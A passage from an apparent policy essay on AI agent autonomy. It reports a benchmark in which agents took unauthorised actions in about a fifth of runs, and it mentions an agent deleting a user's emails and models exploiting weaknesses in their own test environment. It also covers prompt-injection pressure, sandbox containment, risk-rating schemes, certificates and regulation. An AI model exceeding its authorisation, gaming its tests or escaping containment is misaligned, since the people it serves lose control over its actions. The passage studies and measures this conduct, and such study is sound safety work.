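The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised actions, and each task can be completed without them. The agent can contact a simulated user, who replies only when asked. Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each run completed the task and whether the agent had taken an unauthorised action. A human annotator agreed with 97 of 100 sampled judgements on authorisation.

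Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both rates came from runs at high effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation more often in Anthropic's harness (18.9% of runs) than in OpenAI's (13.5%).

Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, almost the same share as among all runs. More reasoning made little difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model, or one that reasons for longer, will follow the company's instructions better.

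The researchers compared pairs of tasks that differed mainly in either harm or malice, to isolate the effect of each. The table shows the percentage of runs with an unauthorised action.

| Model | Action directly harmful | Action not directly harmful | Malicious text | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
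| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 | 21.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.4 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 28.7 |
| All four | 17.9 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 23.5 |

A careful agent should overstep much less often when the consequences are worse. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a statistically clear difference, and the overall difference could be due to chance. If agents in real use are equally insensitive to the stakes, the severity of their unauthorised actions will depend mostly on what they can access.

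Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted text. In the incidents rebuilt in ROGUE-AI, agents also caused harm more often without an attacker. Models may have learned to distrust suspicious instructions without learning to notice when a step that looks helpful goes beyond the request.

Ordinary work should produce a failure rate lower than the 19.2% measured here, because the researchers based the tasks on known failures and added pressure to overstep. However, the judge looked only for the unauthorised actions named in each contract and would have missed others. The runs were also short, with a limit of five minutes and 35 rounds, and did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

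Even people can be unsure what a user has authorised. In one run, a user asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human annotator considered the extra details unauthorised, but the judging model treated them as context.

### What the consultation result means

Agents consulted the simulated user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs where they did not. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, the odds of an unauthorised action were 40% lower in runs where agents consulted the user (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

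This association does not prove that asking prevented the unauthorised actions, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may make the limits of the authorisation easier to notice, which could lead an agent both to ask a question and to behave carefully, and the adjustment would not remove that effect. The researchers also counted any question asked before the task was complete, even if it was unrelated to the unauthorised action or came after it.

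The simulated user is another reason for caution, because it refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed. Real people are less strict, and Yan's participants approved much of the overreach referred to them. Zhang and colleagues accept that studies with real users are needed before anyone interprets the result as a causal benefit.

A direct test of whether asking helps would run the same tasks twice, randomly choosing the runs in which the agent must ask before a doubtful action, and have real people answer. Asking plausibly helps, since a refusal gives the model a clear limit that it may not have inferred. But asking is not enough by itself, because agents still overstepped in about one in seven of the runs in which they asked.

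### A rule for when to ask

A question costs the user time and delays the task, so an agent should ask only when the likely benefit is greater. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. If an action has a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss, the expected loss is $10, and a question that costs $2 of an employee's time is worth asking. Dividing c by L gives the break-even point, which here is a 0.4% chance of being wrong.

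This version assumes that the user always catches the mistake. If the user catches it only with probability q, the agent should ask when

q × p × L > c

and an expected loss of (1 − q) × p × L remains even after the question. A milder action works differently, by reducing L. The agent should compare all its options, including stopping, which costs whatever the unfinished task was worth.

The rule applies only when the authorisation is unclear or when a permitted action might have an unwanted effect. It can't give the agent permission it doesn't have. If an employee has told the agent not to delete anything, the agent may not delete something just because it calculates an expected loss of ten cents.

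### One deletion request at three levels

Suppose an employee of the online shop types "delete last year's test orders", meaning the orders staff created to try out the checkout. The shop also sells water test kits, so a search for "test" finds some real orders too. In this invented example, each agent has a 5% chance of selecting real orders by mistake, and interrupting the employee costs $2.

| Agent | Next action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Break-even chance of error | Decision |
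|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-and-respond | Lists the orders for the employee to delete | $20 | $1.00 | 10% | Proceed |
| Bounded-action | Moves the orders to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | $30 | $1.50 | 6.7% | Proceed and report |
| Open-domain | Permanently deletes the orders from the live database | $5,000 | $250.00 | 0.04% | Ask |

The retrieval agent can produce the list and explain how it chose the orders. Asking first which kind of test the employee meant would take more of the employee's time than the mistake would waste on average. The bounded agent can also proceed as long as it tells the employee where the orders are, because its tool keeps them for 30 days.

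The open-domain agent should ask unless it is at least 99.96% sure of its selection, and it could hardly justify that much confidence. The wording of the question also matters. An employee can easily say yes to "Delete 214 orders?" without thinking, but is more likely to spot the problem if the agent writes that 214 orders match, that nine are paid orders for test kits, and that it proposes to delete only the other 205.

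It might be better still for the agent to make the action milder by first saving a copy of the orders where its later commands can't delete it. The loss from a mistake might then fall from $5,000 to $30, and the expected loss would be $1.50, low enough to proceed without asking. If the agent asked instead, and the employee caught 60% of such mistakes, the expected loss would be $100.

The rule's main weakness is that the agent has to estimate p and L itself. An agent without the information that the shop sells test kits may estimate a near-zero chance of error and never ask. Extra reasoning didn't reduce unauthorised actions in AuthorizationBench, so it may not correct such estimates. The shop can partly avoid the problem by deciding in advance that permanent deletions, payments and messages to customers count as high-loss, however low the agent's estimate of the chance of error.

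### The objection that agents will ask too much

An agent that checks every step of a 100-step task with its user saves little work. Constant questions may also cause approval fatigue. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that repeated confirmation of trivial actions could train users to confirm everything.

The formula can include this cost. Suppose an employee would catch 60% of mistakes when the agent rarely asks, but only 20% after a morning of trivial questions. For the permanent deletion, the expected loss after asking would rise from $100 to $200. The trivial questions would therefore cost the shop $100 on this one request, plus the employee's time.

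The objection is convincing against an agent that asks about everything, but much weaker against one that asks only about rare, serious actions. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, made with 450 people in the United States. Each participant had an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Some participants had to approve every message, some approved only messages that a second model had flagged as sensitive, and some could only watch.

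The participants who approved only flagged messages felt more in control than those who approved everything, and they were better at identifying leaks of private information. But the chat was brief, and this design depends on the second model noticing the sensitive messages. Yan also found that people blocked slightly less overreach when a model decided what to refer to them than when they reviewed every action.

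Agents can also combine several questions into one. In the London example, one message settles the budget, the hotel area and the deadline, so the agent doesn't have to ask before each booking. For agents that run continuously, users can set standing rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define what the agents may do on their own, with a separate check before the agents act. Standing rules reduce questions only if they settle what the agent should do, but most of the rules Yan's participants wrote just told the agent to ask.

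Needless questions made up only a tiny share of the failures users reported in the Reddit collection. They would probably annoy users more if agents asked about every step. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about agents that don't ask when they should.

### Stopping and reporting

An agent should stop when the user tells it to, when its permission expires, or when the only remaining ways to finish are forbidden. Stopping partway can also do damage. If the shop's agent is moving orders from one table to another, an interruption might leave some orders in both tables or in neither.

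Anthropic's constitution compares this to surgery, where a surgeon with doubts should decline the operation rather than stop halfway through. Claude should therefore raise concerns before it starts, if it can. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the agent should prepare for a sudden shutdown before it takes an irreversible step, for example by saving the current state and documenting how to reverse what it has done. The shop's agent could move the orders in small batches and check each one, so that an instruction to stop never leaves more than one batch unfinished.

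After stopping or finishing, the agent has to report its work accurately. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's definition of honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. For the test orders, a good report would tell the employee that the agent deleted 205 orders and left nine that appeared to be real, and where it saved a copy.

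An honest report matters even more when the agent has gone too far. If Emily's agent had reported at once that it had deleted emails, she could have restored them from the bin before the mail service erased them permanently. But even an honest model can't report overstepping it hasn't noticed, so the harness should add its own list of deleted messages to the report.

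## How a level is assigned and which safeguards come with it

An organisation that deploys an agent can decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, instead of leaving the decision to the model. Some organisations use a risk rating for this. Staff answer questions about the agent, a formula or rule turns their answers into a score or tier, and the result helps determine the safeguards. Two rating systems published in 2026 include both autonomy and reach but combine them in different ways, so they can rate the same agent very differently.

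### Twelve scores and one tier

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which researchers at the Responsible AI Institute released in July 2026, is meant for agents that an organisation builds for its own use. An assessor records the agent's type, industry and region, then ticks which of six properties the agent has, such as pursuing a goal or adapting to feedback. This checklist shows whether the software counts as an agent but doesn't affect the rating. The assessor also picks one of the five autonomy levels from Feng's essay.

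Most of the work is scoring twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The last column of the table applies them to the online shop's refund agent. This agent can pay up to $50 per refund and $200 a day, sees one customer's record at a time, and passes only difficult cases to an employee.

| Dimension | Scores 1 if | Scores 3 if | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time | 2 |
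| Decision scope | Its decisions concern one task | Its decisions affect the whole organisation | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Its actions are independent | It runs in continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | It only reads or advises | It has full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
| System reach | It uses one internal system | It uses third-party systems or crosses domains | 2 |
| Blast radius | It could harm one user | It could harm the whole organisation or the public | 1 |
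| Persistence | It has no memory | It has long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | People can undo everything | Nobody can undo the effects, or they cascade | 2 |
| Control authority | It works alone | It directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | It sees public data | It sees regulated or highly valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | It combines no data | It draws inferences across sessions | 1 |
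| Data egress paths | Its outputs are constrained | It can send data out by several tools or external routes | 1 |

An agent goes into Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or if its autonomy level is L5. It goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and into Tier 1 if every score is 1. The refund agent averages 1.58, but it goes into Tier 3 because one dimension scores 3.

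In practice, the highest score decides the tier. The average never changes it, because the average can only exceed 1 if at least one score is 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3. This stops many low scores from hiding a serious one, as the designers intended. In their example, a system that only advises doctors has a low average but lands in Tier 3 because it reads regulated medical data.

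Tier 1 requires documentation, audit logs and basic human supervision. Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. The organisation should repeat the assessment if an agent's abilities, tools or setting change.

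This rule treats every 3 alike, so Feng's unsupervised calculator agent would land in Tier 3 alongside a surgical robot. None of ARC's seven sample agents falls in Tier 1, not even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept. A company that applied the rule strictly could spend much of its review effort on agents that can do little harm.

### A score for each weakness

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, takes another approach in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. It rates one weakness in an agent at a time, not the agent as a whole:

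score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the severity of the technical weakness on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale from 0 to 10. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without approval
- having powerful tools
- taking orders in ordinary language
- using information about its surroundings
- behaving unpredictably
- being hard to audit
- keeping a memory
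- switching identities
- working with other agents
- modifying itself

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial, and 0.67 if strong. A score of at least 9.0 is critical, at least 7.0 high, and at least 4.0 medium.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The technical weakness scores 2.1, but the factors scored for the agent add up to 6.5 and raise the final score to 7.1. When most of a score comes from these factors, OWASP recommends prioritizing limits on the agent's autonomy, tools or memory over patching the software.

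If an assessor accepts the safeguards as strong, M is 0.67, so even the most severe weakness scores at most 6.7, which is medium. OWASP sets M to 1 unless the assessor can show that the safeguards work, and describes 0.67 as a provisional value.

OWASP suggests that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff class each agent as high, moderate or low risk, using both the scores and its own judgement, so a score doesn't trigger a fixed set of safeguards. The risk class determines how thoroughly the company tests the agent, whether a person must stay involved, and whether a senior board must approve its release.

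### The shop's agent under both systems

Suppose a customer with an ordinary account can talk the refund agent into paying a refund the shop doesn't owe. OWASP gives a technical score of 5.3 to a weakness that an ordinary user can exploit over the internet with little effort and that does minor damage to a system's records. The agent scores 1 for acting without approval and 1 for taking instructions in everyday language. It scores 0.5 each for its tools, use of context, unpredictability, poor auditability and memory, so F is 4.5. With the default values of T and M, the result is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 7.4.

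The next table adds three variations. For the agent with full access to the order database, B is 8.7, which is OWASP's figure for a weakness that gives an ordinary user complete control of one system. The agent's tools now score 1, so F rises to 5.0.

| Version of the agent | ARC tier | OWASP score |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool, no approval | 3 | 7.4 (high) |
| Refund tool, an employee approves every refund | 3 | 6.9 (medium) |
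| Full database access, no approval | 3 | 9.3 (critical) |
| Full database access, an employee approves every change | 3 | 9.2 (critical) |

ARC puts all four versions in the same tier, although one can lose $200 in a day and another can destroy the shop's order records. OWASP's formula separates them, mainly because the technical score reflects how much damage an attacker could do.

But OWASP's formula gives approval the most credit where it helps least. Approval lowers the refund agent's score by 0.5 and the database agent's by only 0.1, because the ten factors can only fill the gap between the technical score and 10. Yet in the earlier worst-case calculation, an employee's reviews made no difference while all the refund agent's limits were in place, and mattered most when some were missing. An assessor could correct the scores by also counting approval as a safeguard under M, but would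 then be counting it twice.

ARC's result also depends on one debatable score. ARC gives its sample transaction agent, which executes payments and purchases, a 1 for action authority, although ARC's definitions seem to call for a 3. If the shop scored its refund agent the same way, the agent would drop to Tier 2 and might not need outside validation.

### Whether the ratings predict harm

Nobody has shown that either rating predicts harm. ARC applies its method to seven hypothetical agents and reports no comparison with losses from agents in use. ARC acknowledges that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently, which is a concern because Cihon's raters agreed least when they scored the actions an agent could take.

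OWASP offers a December 2025 survey of its contributors as an external check on its scoring system, but the survey couldn't validate the system because the respondents helped write it. They ranked access control failures as the most severe risk, with manipulation of an agent's goals close behind. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest score in OWASP's ten worked examples. This mismatch doesn't refute the scoring formula, because each example describes a single scenario.

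OWASP warns that the difference between scores of 5 and 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the difference between 9 and 10, so averaging scores is meaningless. A company could collect better evidence of whether the ratings predict losses by recording each agent's rating before release and comparing it with the losses over the following year. Until somebody does this, the ratings are best treated as checklists of questions about reversibility, data and access for a company to answer before it switches an agent on.

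### Autonomy certificates

A company that buys an agent may not want to rely on the seller's own rating. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a digital certificate that states the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts and tools in one operating environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a private company.

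To apply, the developer gives the issuer a working agent and an "autonomy case". This is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. It is modeled on a safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a particular use. The issuer then runs its own private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for changes to the agent or the argument.

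A new tool or environment voids the certificate because it can change when the agent needs to involve its user. If an agent certified at L4 gains a tool that edits a database, it can take consequential actions that the issuer never tested, and nobody knows whether it will ask first. The developer has to submit the updated agent and a new case, although the issuer could process small changes faster. A new model would also require a renewal, so a developer who upgrades often would need a quick and cheap process.

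Certificates could help an issuer or customer decide what to test. Tests of an L4 or L5 agent might focus on long-term planning, and tests of an L2 or L3 agent on whether it consults its user at the right moments. However, a buyer could not judge danger by the level alone. An L2 agent with access to the shop's live database can do more damage after one careless approval than an L5 agent with only a calculator. Similarly, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that does so alone.

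Users can also raise an agent's autonomy after release, as most Claude Code users have done by loosening its permission checks. A certificate would therefore have to cover the loosest settings a product allows, or the product would have to prevent users from exceeding the certified level. The essay reports no trial of such certificates.

### Legal duties that depend on use

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

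These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants for a manager must meet Article 14 even if it can only read and advise, while the shop's open-domain agent generally doesn't have to, even if it could delete the whole order table. Autonomy matters only once a system is classed as high-risk, because Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. This focus on use makes sense for harm to people's jobs, health or rights, which a system with no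 tools can cause, but it does much less to protect a small company from losing its database.

The Act's definition of an AI system includes those with "varying levels of autonomy", so an agent that screens job applicants would fall under it like any other software that does so. ARC therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their spread.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, does depend on the absence of a person. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The rule depends on both autonomy and severity, so it covers an unsupervised agent that rejects loan applications but usually not one that sorts email. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision without reading it, because regulators expect human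 involvement to be meaningful.

US and British rules deal less with autonomy. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, guidance for banks on managing model risk, does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to ARC. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, regardless of how much autonomy customers give the models. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has published views on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. The regulator's powers depend on whether an agent handles personal data.

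### Singapore's approach

Singapore has published much more specific guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version of the framework on 22 January 2026. The current version dates from May and was updated in June. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

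The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates the probability of a failure from its severity. It lists autonomy and task complexity among the factors that affect probability. The range of actions an agent can take, its access to sensitive data and the reversibility of its actions affect severity. Access to outside systems appears under both, since it exposes an agent to attacks and lets its errors spread further.

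This division is clearer than ARC's single tier and mostly right. It leaves out one way autonomy affects severity, which is that gradual damage grows with the time between checks.

The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It recommends enforcing this in software where possible, because an agent may bypass or lose track of a written instruction, as Summer Yue's did. IMDA also advises companies to monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests.

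One of its case studies shows how a company can give the same agent different levels of autonomy. Dayos, a business software company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company rated each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
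|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the user, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to live systems | Takes no action |

Rating each request instead of the whole agent keeps people's attention for the work that needs it. It would also suit the shop, whose agent could answer questions alone but need approval to delete an order. Still, Dayos may be too confident about its first tier. Staff can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but if they discover the mistake in an audit two weeks later, that person may already have copied confidential files. The case study reports that the system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate.

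### The case against fully autonomous agents

Ratings and certificates are based on the assumption that every level of autonomy can be made safe enough with the right safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues disagree about the highest level, arguing that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that an agent that can write and run code beyond preset limits could override whatever control remains. They also find no clear benefit that justifies the danger.

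The paper supports its claim about risk by considering how greater agent autonomy affects 14 values. It concludes that autonomy makes the risks worse for nine of them, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and could bring both benefits and risks for the other five, which include efficiency and equity. It explains plausible mechanisms for these effects but does not measure them.

Several of their examples concern what an agent can access. An agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and one with access to phone calls and social media could publish intimate details. The danger in both cases comes primarily from this access, and supervision would reduce the danger only as far as the supervisor notices what the agent is doing.

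The size of that reduction varies a lot. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they stopped checking and nothing replaced them, about 16% more dangerous commands would get through. If an automated reviewer that catches 89% replaced them, the number would fall by almost nine-tenths, even though people would have given up control. Ceding control therefore raises risk if people give up a check that works without putting an equally good one in its place.

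Whether the top level removes the last check depends on which of the paper's two definitions of full autonomy is used. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at their four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches its developers did not foresee, but other limits, such as a sandbox, can remain in place. If full autonomy only means writing and running code, the argument against it would rule out ordinary coding agents that still have several checks.

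If it means running code beyond all preset limits, the claim is close to true by definition, and the practical worry is that an agent working within limits might get past them. This worry has some support, because OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in the company's own testing environment. A limit that developers consider secure may therefore fail against an agent that can write code to attack it.

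Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, but people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The episode is a good argument for keeping people involved in irreversible decisions, but their involvement helped because they had independent evidence and enough time to examine it. An employee who approves a command from its text alone may lack both the evidence and the time.

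### Replies to the case

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its reach, so a dangerous combination of the two isn't inevitable. A rule could then restrict unsupervised agents with access to live systems without restricting an unsupervised calculator. This argument succeeds against a ban on autonomy as such, but it is less reassuring about what companies will do, since in practice autonomy often increases with reach.

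Feng, McDonald and Zhang also allow that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation or sandbox, where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world. An agent that plays Minecraft alone needs no approval gate. But the environment is seldom completely closed when the work is useful, because somebody eventually takes the results out. A program written in a sandbox can carry a security flaw into the product that uses it. The sandbox also has to keep the agent contained, and OpenAI's experience suggests that developers should test whether it can contain their most capable models before relying on it.

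The third reply is that human involvement sometimes makes results worse. Users may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided when the material is too complex for them to understand. The evidence on agents partly supports this. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a simulated customer's questions led an agent to repeat a payment it had already made correctly. Frequent approvals can also do harm indirectly by causing approval fatigue.

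This reply supports asking people for fewer decisions, but not taking away their power to stop the agent. Feng's highest level keeps an emergency off switch, so people still have some control, which Mitchell and colleagues demand even of far more capable future systems. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The harder problem is that an off switch formally meets the demand but can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.
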